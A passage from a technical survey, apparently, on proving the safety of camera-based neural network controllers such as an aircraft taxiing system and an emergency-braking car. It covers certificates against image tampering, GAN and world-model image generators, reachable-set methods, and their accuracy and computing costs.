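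For a network like TaxiNet, which outputs a position directly, the system could take the median of the estimates from the five masked copies. If tampering altered at most two of these estimates, the median would stay between the smallest and largest of the five estimates from the untampered image. But about four-fifths of the columns in each copy would be filled in by guesswork, so that range might be wide.

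Even a certificate in metres would cover only one image, so each new image along the route would need its own. A vehicle with a fast enough computer could certify each image as it arrived and stop if the range of possible positions became too wide. This would be a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't prove in advance that the certificates will hold along the whole route.

### An attacker who reacts to the vehicle

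An attacker may also change the tampering during the drive. In a trial in *Beyond Crash* (2026), switching between patches in a preset order made a vehicle steer left, straight and right. A more capable attacker could choose each patch after seeing how the vehicle responded to the last one.

This makes no difference if every frame has a worst-case error limit, because the induction already allows any sequence of errors within that limit. It matters when the defence relies on random noise and its guarantee over the whole run is only probabilistic.

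Randomized smoothing of a controller is a defence of that kind. The system adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each image before the network processes it. For a single image, the noisy versions follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the clean image. Tampering shifts the centre by the L2 size of the change and leaves the shape the same. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so an outcome that is very likely with the clean image is still likely with the tampered one.

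The single-image argument does not extend to a whole run treated as one very long image. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain why in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a run has two frames. The vehicle's response to the first one reveals something about the random noise in it, so the attacker can brighten the second image if that noise was positive and darken it if it was negative. The single-image argument requires the tampered cloud to be a shifted copy of the clean one, but this attack moves the two halves of the cloud in opposite directions.

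Their theorem shows that the single-image formula still holds. Let p be the probability that a run has some desired property when nobody tampers with the images. If the L2 size of all the changes in the run taken together is at most B, the probability under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof first shows that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random. It then works backward through the run and moves the budget for each frame into the frame before it. This is possible because, with Gaussian noise, only the size of a shift affects the worst case, not its direction. In the end, the whole budget goes into a single number in the first frame, where the attacker has no earlier noise to react to. The shift is now fixed, so the single-image argument applies. Kumar and colleagues call this step an adaptive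 Neyman-Pearson lemma, after a classical result in statistics.

The guarantee concerns the whole run, and the paper applies it to total reward, the score that reinforcement learning is designed to maximise. For the taxiing aircraft, the reward could be 1 if it stays within 10 m throughout the run and 0 otherwise, and the theorem would then limit the chance of leaving the runway. If the reward were a sum of points for good tracking, a run with one large excursion could still score well. The theorem does not limit the deviation in metres at a particular moment in either case.

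The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Suppose the aircraft stays on the runway in 99.9 percent of clean runs, and the attacker can change each frame by up to σ/4 in L2 norm. Over 16 frames, B = √16 · σ/4 = σ, so the aircraft stays on the runway with a probability of at least 98.2 percent. Over 320 frames, B is about 4.5σ, and the guaranteed probability drops to 8 percent.

The noise also has to be large compared with the tampering. Changing one of TinyTaxiNet's 128 pixels from black to white in each of 16 frames requires a budget B of 4. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of 4, four times the range from black to white, which would obscure the image.

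Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks and two Atari games, but not on a vehicle with a camera. In Pong and Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended agents achieved under attack. The main Pong test lasted one round, or about 100 steps, and the certificates did not scale to a full game. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed an optimisation method that bounds the average reward directly.

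### Searching every run the attacker could cause

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) bounds the total reward in two ways. One adds noise to the whole run and gives the same formula as policy smoothing, with B equal to the limit per frame times the square root of the number of frames. The analysis treats the tampering as a fixed sequence, so it doesn't by itself cover an attacker who reacts to the noise. Because the formulas match, Kumar and colleagues' theorem should extend the bound to such an attacker.

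The other method is closer to a reachable-set calculation. At each state, the controller averages the network's score for every action over many noisy copies of the input. The gap between the best score and each other score determines how much tampering it would take to make the controller choose a different action. The algorithm then follows every run that the attacker could cause within the tampering limit, and the lowest total reward among them is the guaranteed minimum. Since the search includes every action the attacker could force at each state, the attacker gains no advantage by adapting from frame to frame.

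This method needs a finite list of actions and an environment in which each action, taken from a given state, always leads to the same next state. The taxiing controller outputs a continuous steering angle, and light and weather can change the next image. If the attacker could force either of two actions at every frame, there would also be 65,536 possible runs to search after 16 frames and about 10⁹⁶ after 320. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by skipping branches and reusing earlier results, but in Pong they still obtained useful guarantees only for small amounts of noise and tampering.

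No published work since 2025 appears to combine a patch certificate with vehicle motion. Lyu and colleagues suggest extending their masks to video, which would cover several frames but not how steering changes the next one. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) is an earlier attempt to link certified perception to driving. It guarantees that a perception model's predictions stay within a defined set of labels if the tampering is below a certain size, and it examines how attacks on the model affect a driving system's speed and stability. Its certificate covers labels, so a proof about lateral deviation would still need a limit on the error in position and heading.

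## The taxiing proof with a learned image generator

Certificates against tampering start from a recorded image, so they don't cover views the camera has not yet recorded. Katz, Corso and colleagues removed this restriction in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, released in 2021 and published in a journal a year later. They trained a second neural network to generate images of the runway from any position and heading, then proved that the aircraft is safe for every image this network can generate.

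### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) on 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. A cGAN consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator produces an image from the position p, the heading θ and a few random numbers. The discriminator takes an image with p and θ and estimates whether the image came from the data or from the generator. Because it receives p and θ, it should reject a sharp image that has the centerline in the wrong place.

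The random numbers are latent variables, which represent whatever in the image the position and heading don't determine. For example, the dashes of the centerline move through the image as an aircraft rolls along the runway at constant p and θ. The taxiing generator has two latents to represent all such differences, and neither has a preassigned meaning.

The first generator was a convolutional network too complicated for the proof. According to Cai and colleagues, a smaller fully connected network, trained to imitate its images, then replaced it. Katz's 2023 slides, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, show images from the large generator beside those from two small networks, one trained against a discriminator and the other by direct supervision. The proof uses only the small network, so it omits any view that network failed to reproduce.

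The generator's 128 output pixels are the steering network's inputs, so the two can be joined into a single network that takes four numbers (p, θ and the two latents) and returns the estimates p̂ and θ̂. The images are the values of a middle layer in this network, so the proof doesn't have to describe the set of possible images separately. Cai and colleagues count eight fully connected layers in the joined network. The early layers have 256 ReLUs each, while the whole steering network designed by Julian and colleagues has 32, so the generator makes up most of the network that the proof has to analyse.

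### A steering range for every cell

The proof divides the plane of positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 rectangular cells. In the version that Cai and colleagues reran, the grid covers positions up to 11 m on either side of the line and headings up to 30° either way, so each of its 16,384 cells is about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high.

For each cell, the proof requires the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce from any p and θ in the cell and any latents in their allowed range. Sampling could miss extreme values between the sampled points. Katz and colleagues used DeepZ, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and, where it cannot represent the resulting set exactly, uses a larger set that contains it.

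The rounding happens at the ReLUs. Suppose the input x to a ReLU can be anything from −1 to 1, so its output runs from 0 to 1. Because the ReLU's graph bends at zero, DeepZ encloses it in a strip between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The strip contains every true output, but it ranges from −0.5 to 1, and a ReLU never produces negative values. Over many layers, this excess can accumulate until the steering range is too wide to be useful.

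Branch and bound reduces the excess by cutting the set of inputs into pieces. If we cut the example at x = 0, the output is 0 on the left piece and x on the right piece, so the combined range is 0 to 1, with no excess. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, one cut removes only some of the excess, so the algorithm keeps cutting the pieces with the most extreme bounds until the range is tight enough.

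Because the joined network has only four inputs, halving each input's range once makes 16 pieces. Doing the same for the steering network alone, which takes 128 pixels as input, would make about 3 × 10³⁸.

### One cell by hand

Take the cell in which p runs from 1.89 to 2.06 m and θ from −0.47° to 0°. The aircraft is about 2 m off the line and pointing slightly towards it. With perfect estimates, the steering law would give angles from −1.53° to −1.19°. Suppose that DeepZ returns a wider range of −2.0° to −0.7°, because the generated images vary and the network makes mistakes. (This range is invented, but the remaining numbers follow from it.)

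The next step relies on the dynamics being monotonic. A larger starting heading or steering angle always leads to a larger heading a second later, and increasing p, θ or φ never makes the next p smaller. The extremes therefore occur at two corners, so the dynamics model only needs to be run twice, for twenty motion steps each time.

| | Start p | Start θ | Steering φ | p after 1 s | θ after 1 s |
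|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest corner | 1.89 m | −0.47° | −2.0° | 1.77 m | −2.47° |
| Highest corner | 2.06 m | 0° | −0.7° | 2.03 m | −0.70° |

Every aircraft that starts in the cell is in the box between these two results when the camera takes the next picture. The box overlaps two columns and five rows of the grid, so the cell has ten successors.

The calculation rounds outward in two ways. The lowest corner combines the strongest turn with the position and heading that need the weakest one, although the network may never produce that combination. The ten cells also cover about 70 percent more area than the box, and the next step must start from all of them. When Cai and colleagues applied the method to an actual cell roughly 5 m from the line, they found 18 successors after one second and 55 after two.

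### From successors to the edge and the centre

Once every cell has a list of successors, the neural networks are no longer needed. The rest of the proof follows the links between cells and their successors, either forward or backward.

For the edge property, the algorithm first marks every cell that extends beyond 10 m. It then marks each cell that has at least one marked successor, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new:

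marked(next round) = marked ∪ {cells with a successor in marked}

The process stops because the number of cells is finite. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway indefinitely, because no sequence of arrows leads from that cell to the edge. A marked cell is inconclusive, since the arrows leading from it to the edge may exist only because of the rounding.

For the settling property, the algorithm works forwards from a set of starting cells:

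R(next second) = all successors of the cells in R

If R stops changing, it is an invariant set. The starting set includes positions within 10 m of the line and headings within 10°, and it touches about 5,200 cells of the grid that Cai and colleagues used.

### What the proof established

Katz and colleagues found safe starting states across the runway, with the inconclusive ones near its edge. Many of the inconclusive states must be unsafe, because even with perfect estimates, the steering law can't keep an aircraft on the runway if it starts within about 0.4 m of the edge pointing 10° outward, or within about 2.2 m pointing 30° outward. The calculation doesn't separate these true failures from false alarms.

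The forward calculation settled into a region around the centerline after 16 seconds. This is the stronger of the two results because it holds for every state in the starting set. When Cai and colleagues repeated the calculation with the same starting set, it settled after 22 seconds. Small differences in the computed steering ranges could explain the different times, and both runs support the conclusion that the calculation settles.

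In the rerun, the final region contained 661 cells, or 4 percent of the grid. It probably extends well past 1.5 m from the line. To fit within 1.5 m, a region of that area would have to span about 18° of heading at every position. In the linearised loop, errors of up to 1 m and 2° allow a span of only about 11°, and constant errors of that size put the aircraft 2.2 m off the line.

That would miss Boeing's main requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* also used a weaker version, under which aircraft that start up to 8 m off the line must come within 1.5 m of it in 10 seconds and then stay there. The proof gives a guarantee of the same form, but the aircraft has longer to reach the final region, which is probably wider. Some of the extra width comes from rounding, and later methods have reduced it.

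The result also depends on the size of the grid cells. Cai and colleagues doubled the cells' width and height and started from positions within 9 m and headings within 10°. The calculated set then crossed the runway edge at 3 seconds, so the original method could no longer prove the edge property. This was a false alarm, because a more precise calculation on the same coarse grid proved that the aircraft stayed on the runway.

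### Safe for every image the generator can draw

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to images that the generator models, which is the main limit of their proof. Cai and colleagues likewise say that safety with a cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, though they value the method as an analysis that goes beyond tests and simulations.

A flight simulator approximates the real runway, the convolutional generator approximates the simulator's images, and the small generator used in the proof approximates the convolutional one. Comparing generated images with the training data can reveal errors in the two generators, but not in the simulator.

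The training set also has fewer images (10,000) than the grid has cells (16,384), so at least 6,384 cells contain no training image. Where a cell has only one image, the data shows the runway from a single point along its length, not how the view changes from there. The generator fills these gaps by interpolation. That may work well for a straight white line on grey tarmac, since the view changes smoothly with position, but the proof assumes the interpolated images are accurate.

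### What recall measures

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured its recall, the share of simulator images that it can reproduce. An image counts as reproduced if some generated image differs from it by no more than a chosen maximum deviation. Allowing a larger deviation raises the recall, so they plotted recall as a curve and used these curves to compare an earlier version of the generator with a later one.

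Recall is the right property to check. The proof remains valid if the generator produces images that no camera would record, although the steering ranges become wider than necessary and may cause false alarms. But if the generator fails to produce an image that the camera does record, the aircraft may steer in a way that the proof does not cover. A metric that measured only realism would not detect missing images, because a generator that produced one perfect image per state would score very well.

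Still, this measurement is weaker than the proof requires. Katz describes it as a recall metric on the training data, so it measures how well the generator reproduces the images it learned from. Images from another stretch of the runway, or from the same stretch on another day, would be a harder test. Akinwande and colleagues later compared generators on held-out images, and their newer model reproduced these more faithfully.

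A proof about every image also needs a recall of 100 percent. At 95 percent, 500 of the 10,000 training images would lie outside the set. Recall is an average, so it doesn't show whether those images are spread evenly or come mostly from the difficult views near the edge.

Another choice is the maximum deviation. The curves shown by Katz extend to a deviation of 2.5, which is more than a single pixel can change on a scale from 0 to 1, so the measure presumably combines differences over the whole image. If it is the L2 norm of the difference between the two images, a deviation of 1 could mean that every pixel is off by about 0.09, or that one pixel has changed from black to white.

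Much smaller differences can affect the steering. Julian and colleagues steered the simulated aircraft off the taxiway with changes of at most 0.028 per pixel in every frame, or at most 0.32 per image in L2 norm. They chose the changes to do as much harm as possible, and their steering law had different gains, so an ordinary generator error of that size would usually do far less harm. But an image that counts as reproduced at a deviation of 0.5 can still differ from every generated image by more than those attacks changed each frame.

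If every camera image were within a distance d of some generated image from the same cell, and the steering angle changed by at most L degrees per unit of distance, then widening each cell's steering range by Ld degrees on both sides would extend the proof to camera images. But the bound d would have to hold for every image the camera can take, and recall measures only the share of collected images that are close to generated ones.

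### The narrowed latent range

The set of images the proof covers also depends on the range of the two latents. Katz and colleagues restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8 after their first verification results showed artefacts.

This is done because a generator often draws poor images at extreme latent values, and a distorted centerline that no camera would record can produce a wild steering angle. The danger that then appears in the proof comes from the generator, not the aircraft.

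But the cut may also have removed valid images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses two latents per image, which *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes as Gaussian. If they follow a standard normal distribution, both fall within ±0.8 in only about a third of random draws. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the share is 64 percent. Either way, the proof leaves out a large share of the images the generator can produce. The recall measurement supports the proof only if it used the same restricted range.

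Another weakness is that the set was narrowed after an unfavourable result, which calls for independent evidence that the excluded images were unrealistic. One could, for example, find the latents that best reproduce each image in a fresh set of recordings and check that nearly all of these latents fall within ±0.8.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* raises the opposite problem with latents in general. Because latents have no physical meaning, engineers set their limits too wide, and the proof has to cover many images that the system never produces. A box of latents can have both problems, since it may include impossible images while omitting real ones. Akinwande and colleagues point out that such a box corresponds to no clear range of conditions. For example, an airport operator can't translate ±0.8 into permitted hours of daylight or an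 acceptable amount of worn paint.

### A skid mark or a painted spot

Whether the proof covers a skid mark, a puddle or a spot of paint depends first on what remains of it after the image is reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Each value in the reduced image is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a 16-by-16-pixel square of the original.

A dark skid mark on bare tarmac mostly disappears in this step, because the 16 brightest pixels are still ordinary tarmac unless the mark covers more than 240 of the 256. Rubber on the centerline does affect the value, because it darkens the bright pixels that the network relies on.

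Bright marks have a much larger effect. A white spot that fills just 4 by 4 pixels of a square makes that square's value white. A puddle that reflects the sky can also affect parts of the image it doesn't touch, because the last step shifts all values to keep their mean at 0.5. If the puddle raises 20 of the values by 0.5, this step lowers all 128 by about 0.08, including those for squares that contain the centerline.

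The generator is very unlikely to draw such a spot if the training images contained nothing like it. At a fixed position and heading, its images depend on only two numbers, so they form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. The generator was trained to match images of 200 m of runway, and the discriminator would have penalised an extra white spot as a sign of a fake. The generator is even less likely to produce an adversarial marking, which is designed to mislead the steering network. The proof therefore gives no direct guarantee for images containing either.

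However, an image outside the set isn't necessarily dangerous, because after the first stage the proof uses only the steering range of each cell. If the steering network outputs an angle inside that range for such an image, the rest of the proof still holds.

In the cell worked out above, the range was −2.0° to −0.7°, and the correct angle at its centre is about −1.4°. If a spot shifts the position estimate by 0.5 m, the steering angle changes by 0.37° and stays within the range. A 1 m shift changes the angle by 0.74°, which puts it outside the range in either direction, so the proof no longer applies.

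The aircraft would probably stay on the runway even then. A lasting position error moves it about the same distance off the line, so with exact heading estimates the error would have to reach nearly 10 m to take it to the runway edge. Modest marks therefore threaten the proof that the aircraft settles near the centre, and Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, more than they threaten the claim that it stays on the runway.

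This also suggests a test that is more direct than recall because it checks the quantity the proof uses. Engineers could take new images with known positions and headings, including some with skid marks and painted spots, run the steering network on each one and check whether the angle lies within the range for its cell. An angle outside the range would show a gap in the proof's assumptions even if the generated images looked perfect, and one inside it would support the proof even if the generator could never have drawn the spot. A finite number of such tests can't establish the ranges for all images.

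## Tighter reachable sets and more faithful image models

The original taxiing proof shows that the aircraft settles in a region near the centerline, but the computed region is larger than the true one because the calculation rounds outward. Cai and colleagues kept the GAN generator and made the calculation more precise. Other groups have since replaced the generator with image models that match the simulator's pictures more closely or are easier to analyse.

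### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues trace the excess to two sources. One-step error arises within a single control period because the original method combines the extremes of position, heading and steering, even if the network never steers that way from that state. The method also encloses the result in a rectangle, although the true set may be thin and curved.

The toy cart shows how much this can widen the calculated range. The cart starts between 2 and 4 m from the line and moves back by half its estimated distance, so the correction is between 0.75 and 2.25 m. If we treat position and correction as unrelated, we have to allow for a cart at 2 m moving back 2.25 m and a cart at 4 m moving back only 0.75 m. The calculated range after one second is then −0.25 to 3.25 m, while the true range is 0.75 to 2.25 m.

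For a starting range of width w, the true width after one second is 0.5w + 0.5 m, but the loose calculation gives 1.5w + 0.5 m. The original proof depends on a fine grid because cutting the range into narrow cells keeps w small and removes most of the excess.

Multi-step error arises between control periods, when the method expands the calculated set to fill whole grid cells and starts the next step from all of them.

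### Composition and unrolling

Composition reduces one-step error by combining the dynamics model, the generator and the steering network into a single calculation from the present state to the next. For the cart, the combined formula is x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e, where e is the estimation error. After simplification, the position x appears only once, so the formula gives the true range.

For the aircraft, Cai and colleagues first added the dynamics as an extra network layer and ran α,β-CROWN, a tool that passes upper and lower bounds through a network. This failed because the tool's first rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90°, where the tangent in the dynamics model becomes infinite.

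They then used star sets, which describe a region as a centre plus variable amounts of several direction vectors, with linear limits on the amounts. The same amounts carry through every layer, so each output in the final set can still be matched to its input. Wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, the tool nnenum splits the set in two, which keeps the network calculation exact.

The method still has to approximate the sine and tangent in the dynamics, so it replaces each curve with a straight line and adds an allowance for the largest gap between them. Over the half-degree height of one cell, the allowance for sideways movement is only about a thousandth of a millimetre per motion step.

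Unrolling reduces multi-step error by joining several control periods into one larger network and rounding to the grid only at the end. Rounding the cart's position to whole metres every second gives a range of −1 to 2 m after two seconds, while rounding only after the second step gives 0 to 2 m. The proof must still cover the moments in between, so when the tool calculates two steps at once, it also runs the one-step version from each starting set.

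Each extra step makes the network deeper and adds two latents for the new image, so two steps of taxiing need six inputs instead of four.

### A smaller region around the centerline

From a single cell, composition reduced the number of successor cells after one second from 18 to 13. After two seconds, the original method gave 55 cells, composition gave 40, and composition with two-step unrolling gave 25.

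The differences persisted when Cai and colleagues started from the full range of positions within 10 m and headings within 10°:

| Method | Cells at convergence | Share of the grid | Taxiing time to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 661 | 4.0% | 22 s |
| Composition | 383 | 2.3% | 22 s |
| Composition and two-step unrolling | 240 | 1.5% | 26 s |

The original region is 175 percent larger than the two-step region, so the two-step region is about 64 percent smaller. The paper's conclusion calls this a 175 percent reduction, which is impossible for an area. The later convergence at 26 seconds doesn't count against the two-step method, since a tighter set can keep shrinking after a looser one has stopped.

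The smaller region would fit within 1.5 m of the line, as Boeing requires, if its headings spanned about 6.4° at every position, compared with 18° for the original region. So the cell count no longer suggests that the region is too wide, but it doesn't prove that the region meets the requirement.

Precision matters more on harder problems. With cells twice as wide and high, composition alone, like the original method, failed to prove the edge property, and only two-step unrolling succeeded. In another test, the controller had less training and brought the aircraft back more slowly. The original method's reachable set crossed the runway edge after 15 seconds, while both new methods proved the aircraft safe.

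The improvement takes a lot of computing time. On a single machine, composition would take about 51 hours for the taxiing grid, and two-step unrolling would take about 3,955 hours, or more than five months. Cai and colleagues report no three-step result for taxiing.

### Emergency braking as a test of scale

To test larger networks, Cai and colleagues used a benchmark in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle ahead. It involves no steering, so its results give no limit on lateral deviation. But it has the same loop of camera, network and motion, and its 32-by-32-pixel images contain 8 times as many values as TinyTaxiNet's input in grey and 24 times as many in colour.

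The state consists of the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s. A grid divides this space into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and the controller updates 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each cell and found collisions from 3,463 cells.

Most of those collisions are unavoidable. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop. In nearly a third of the state space, even immediate full braking comes too late. (Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark should note that the deceleration formula printed by Cai and colleagues, 0.009u + 0.0042, appears to be in scaled units. It matches the released constants if it gives the fraction of 30 m/s lost in each 0.05-second step.)

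These networks were too large for the exact star-set calculation and used functions other than ReLUs. The braking dynamics are linear, though, so the extra-layer form of composition worked with α,β-CROWN.

One-step analysis proved no cells safe, not even those where the car is almost stationary and nearly 60 m from the obstacle. In 0.05 seconds, a lightly braking car may lose only 0.13 m/s, which is less than the height of a cell. After rounding, its highest possible speed is unchanged, but its possible position has moved one cell closer to the obstacle. Over repeated steps, the calculated set reaches the obstacle.

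Two-step unrolling proved 384 cells safe, and three-step unrolling proved 2,669. The other 3,868 remained undecided.

### Why slower control made the proof easier

When Cai and colleagues reduced the controller's update rate to 10 and then 5 times a second, the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7 and 4.4 percent. But three-step analysis now proved most of the remaining cells safe, leaving only 7.4 percent of the grid undecided at 10 updates a second and 3.5 percent at 5.

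The results follow a clear pattern when we arrange them by the time between roundings, which is the control period multiplied by the number of unrolled steps:

| Time between roundings | Updates per second and steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20, one step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20, two steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10, one step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20, three steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10, two steps | 2,892 |
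| 0.20 s | 5, one step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10, three steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5, two steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5, three steps | 6,035 |

(The appendix table swaps the labels for 5 and 20 updates a second. The main text has them the right way round.)

Slower control therefore helps in almost the same way as unrolling. The car moves farther across the grid between roundings, so each rounding adds less error relative to the distance moved.

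The taxiing benchmark benefits from the same effect because its controller updates only once a second. At 20 updates a second, an aircraft pointing 5° towards the line would move only about 2 cm closer to it between images, or an eighth of a grid cell. A grid proof for a fast lane-keeping controller would therefore have the same difficulty as the braking proof, unless it used a much finer grid or unrolled many more steps.

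More state variables would also increase computing time, which Cai and colleagues warn could grow exponentially beyond two dimensions. Adding speed to the taxiing state and dividing it into 128 intervals would increase the number of cells from 16,384 to about 2.1 million.

### Image models without latents

Tighter reachable sets remove false alarms but don't expand the range of images the generator can produce. They can also make the missing images matter more. The loose set in the original proof gives some accidental protection, because a camera image outside the generator's range may still lead to a state inside that set. A smaller perception error is enough to take the vehicle outside a tighter set.

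In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the generator with a network that produces exactly one image for each vehicle state. The network is a world model, a learned model of what a system will observe. It is deterministic because it has no latent variables, so the proof needs to consider only the range of vehicle states.

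Training minimises the sum of two errors:

loss = weighted pixel error + λ × (action on generated image − action on true image)²

The pixel weights emphasise dark areas because the important objects in the tested tasks are dark. A runway model would need the opposite weighting because the centerline is bright. The second term penalises images that make the controller act differently than it would on the real images, which is useful because the rest of the loop responds only to the controller's output. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, adding this term reduced a 95 percent bound on the gap between real and modelled runs from 0.111 to 0.093, compared with 1.472 for the GAN.

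The revised version of the paper, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, covers four tasks, including braking but not steering. With the same starting sets and verification tool, Geng and colleagues obtained reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. They also found that the networks, rather than the dynamics, caused on average 67 to 78 percent of the remaining excess. The networks' share was highest for large starting sets, where the images vary most.

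These tasks suit a model without latents. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function that gives one image for each state, leaving no other variation for latents to represent. On the runway, the moving centerline dashes break this assumption. Adding the position along the dash pattern as a third state variable could fix this, since that position advances by a known 5 m each second. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

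### Physical quantities as latents

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents but gave them physical meanings. In their stochastic world model, the state determines the layout of the image, and a few measured quantities determine its appearance. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°. They recorded 240 simulated drives in one town, keeping the sun fixed during each one, and trained the model on 150 of them.

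The latents enter by rescaling and shifting an internal image map:

new map = (1 + γ(z)) × old map + β(z)

Here z stands for the latents, and γ and β are linear functions of z with separate values for each channel of the map. The network does this once near the end and again on the almost finished image. This can brighten, darken or fade patterns that the state has already placed, but it probably can't move them freely. That could matter for a low sun, which changes the light and lengthens shadows.

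The designers also avoided operations that verification tools bound poorly, such as division by an input-dependent quantity. The product in the formula needs an approximation, so a standard method encloses it between linear bounds.

Akinwande and colleagues compared the image models on images held out from the world models' training. In the table, RMSE is the typical pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a value of 1 means two images are identical.

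| Task | Image model | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN from the original proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
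| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing result is convincing as a comparison of images. At almost the same size, the world model has 21 percent lower error than the small GAN, even though the small GAN learned from a larger GAN trained on all 10,000 images, including the test images.

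The braking comparison is less fair. Each GAN generated its images with the latents at the centre of their range, while the colour world model received each image's true sun altitude. The GANs' training data is also unpublished, so it may have differed from the test scenes. The world models were trained directly on pixel error and SSIM, the kinds of measure used in the table.

Even the best taxiing model's errors are too large to ignore. Its RMSE of 0.032 over 128 pixels corresponds to an L2 norm of about 0.36, slightly more than the 0.32 change per image that Julian and colleagues needed to steer the simulated aircraft off the taxiway. Most modelling errors would do less harm than those deliberate changes, but we can't establish that from pixel accuracy alone.

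Akinwande and colleagues measured only the image fidelity of the new taxiing model and ran no proofs with it, so the 240-cell result still depends on the older GAN.

### Every braking cell resolved

Akinwande and colleagues also built a new verification procedure for the braking benchmark. It follows each starting cell separately for up to 238 steps, instead of rounding to a shared grid along the way. It resolved all 10,000 cells on the grey version with the original GAN.

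Simulation found collisions from 3,464 of the cells. Forward reachable sets proved 2,208 cells safe, and tighter bounds combined with smaller subdivisions proved another 551 safe. Unrolling several steps added only three more. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why unrolling helped so little, but one possible reason is that their forward method has no grid rounding for it to remove.

The remaining 3,774 cells needed backward analysis, which calculates the states from which a collision is possible. The procedure follows the car forward for a while, then checks whether its possible states overlap with that set. If the car is at least 20 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 8 m/s, even the lightest braking in the model stops it within 13 m, so the proof doesn't have to cover the remaining images.

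The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but the earlier paper's appendix gives that figure for a controller that updates 10 times a second rather than 20, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The completed proof also covers very little visual variation. The GAN's four latents were drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, but the proof limits each to ±0.01. A random draw has about four chances in a billion of falling within those limits, so the result is close to a proof about one image at each distance. The generator's images also scored only 0.449 on SSIM. Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that the bounds hold despite floating-point rounding errors in the software library.

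For the colour version, they used the more faithful world model. They proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions starting from another 3,498. This resolved just over 80 percent of the grid and took 550 GPU-hours. They had analysed only three of the other 1,825 cells, and they estimate that the complete calculation would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

### The cost of attention layers

The colour result required a simpler perception network. The original benchmark uses attention layers, which let the network combine information from distant parts of an image. These layers multiply several uncertain quantities together, so verification tools have difficulty finding tight bounds. Akinwande and colleagues used convolutional layers for the main result and compared three networks with a budget of about 10 GPU-hours each:

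| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

At similar size and accuracy, using attention cut the number of proved cells by more than half. The full-size network was more than twice as accurate as the others but had only a twelfth as many proved cells as the convolutional one. Cai and colleagues also found attention harder to analyze. At 10 updates a second, three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours with convolutional networks and 3,609 with the attention version.

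If a steering network is easier to verify but makes larger errors, the proof may establish only a wider limit on deviation, which could defeat its purpose. For example, a constant position error of 1 m leaves the taxiing aircraft about 1 m off the line, however precise the reachable-set calculation is.

### Training a controller that is easier to prove safe

Another way to reduce the computation is to change the controller and check fewer starting states. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, did both for taxiing and lane following. Their image generator produces 8-by-16 greyscale images from the vehicle's state and ten latent variables.

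They sample individual starting states instead of covering the plane with cells. For each sample, a verification tool checks every latent value at every step. If V of N samples pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

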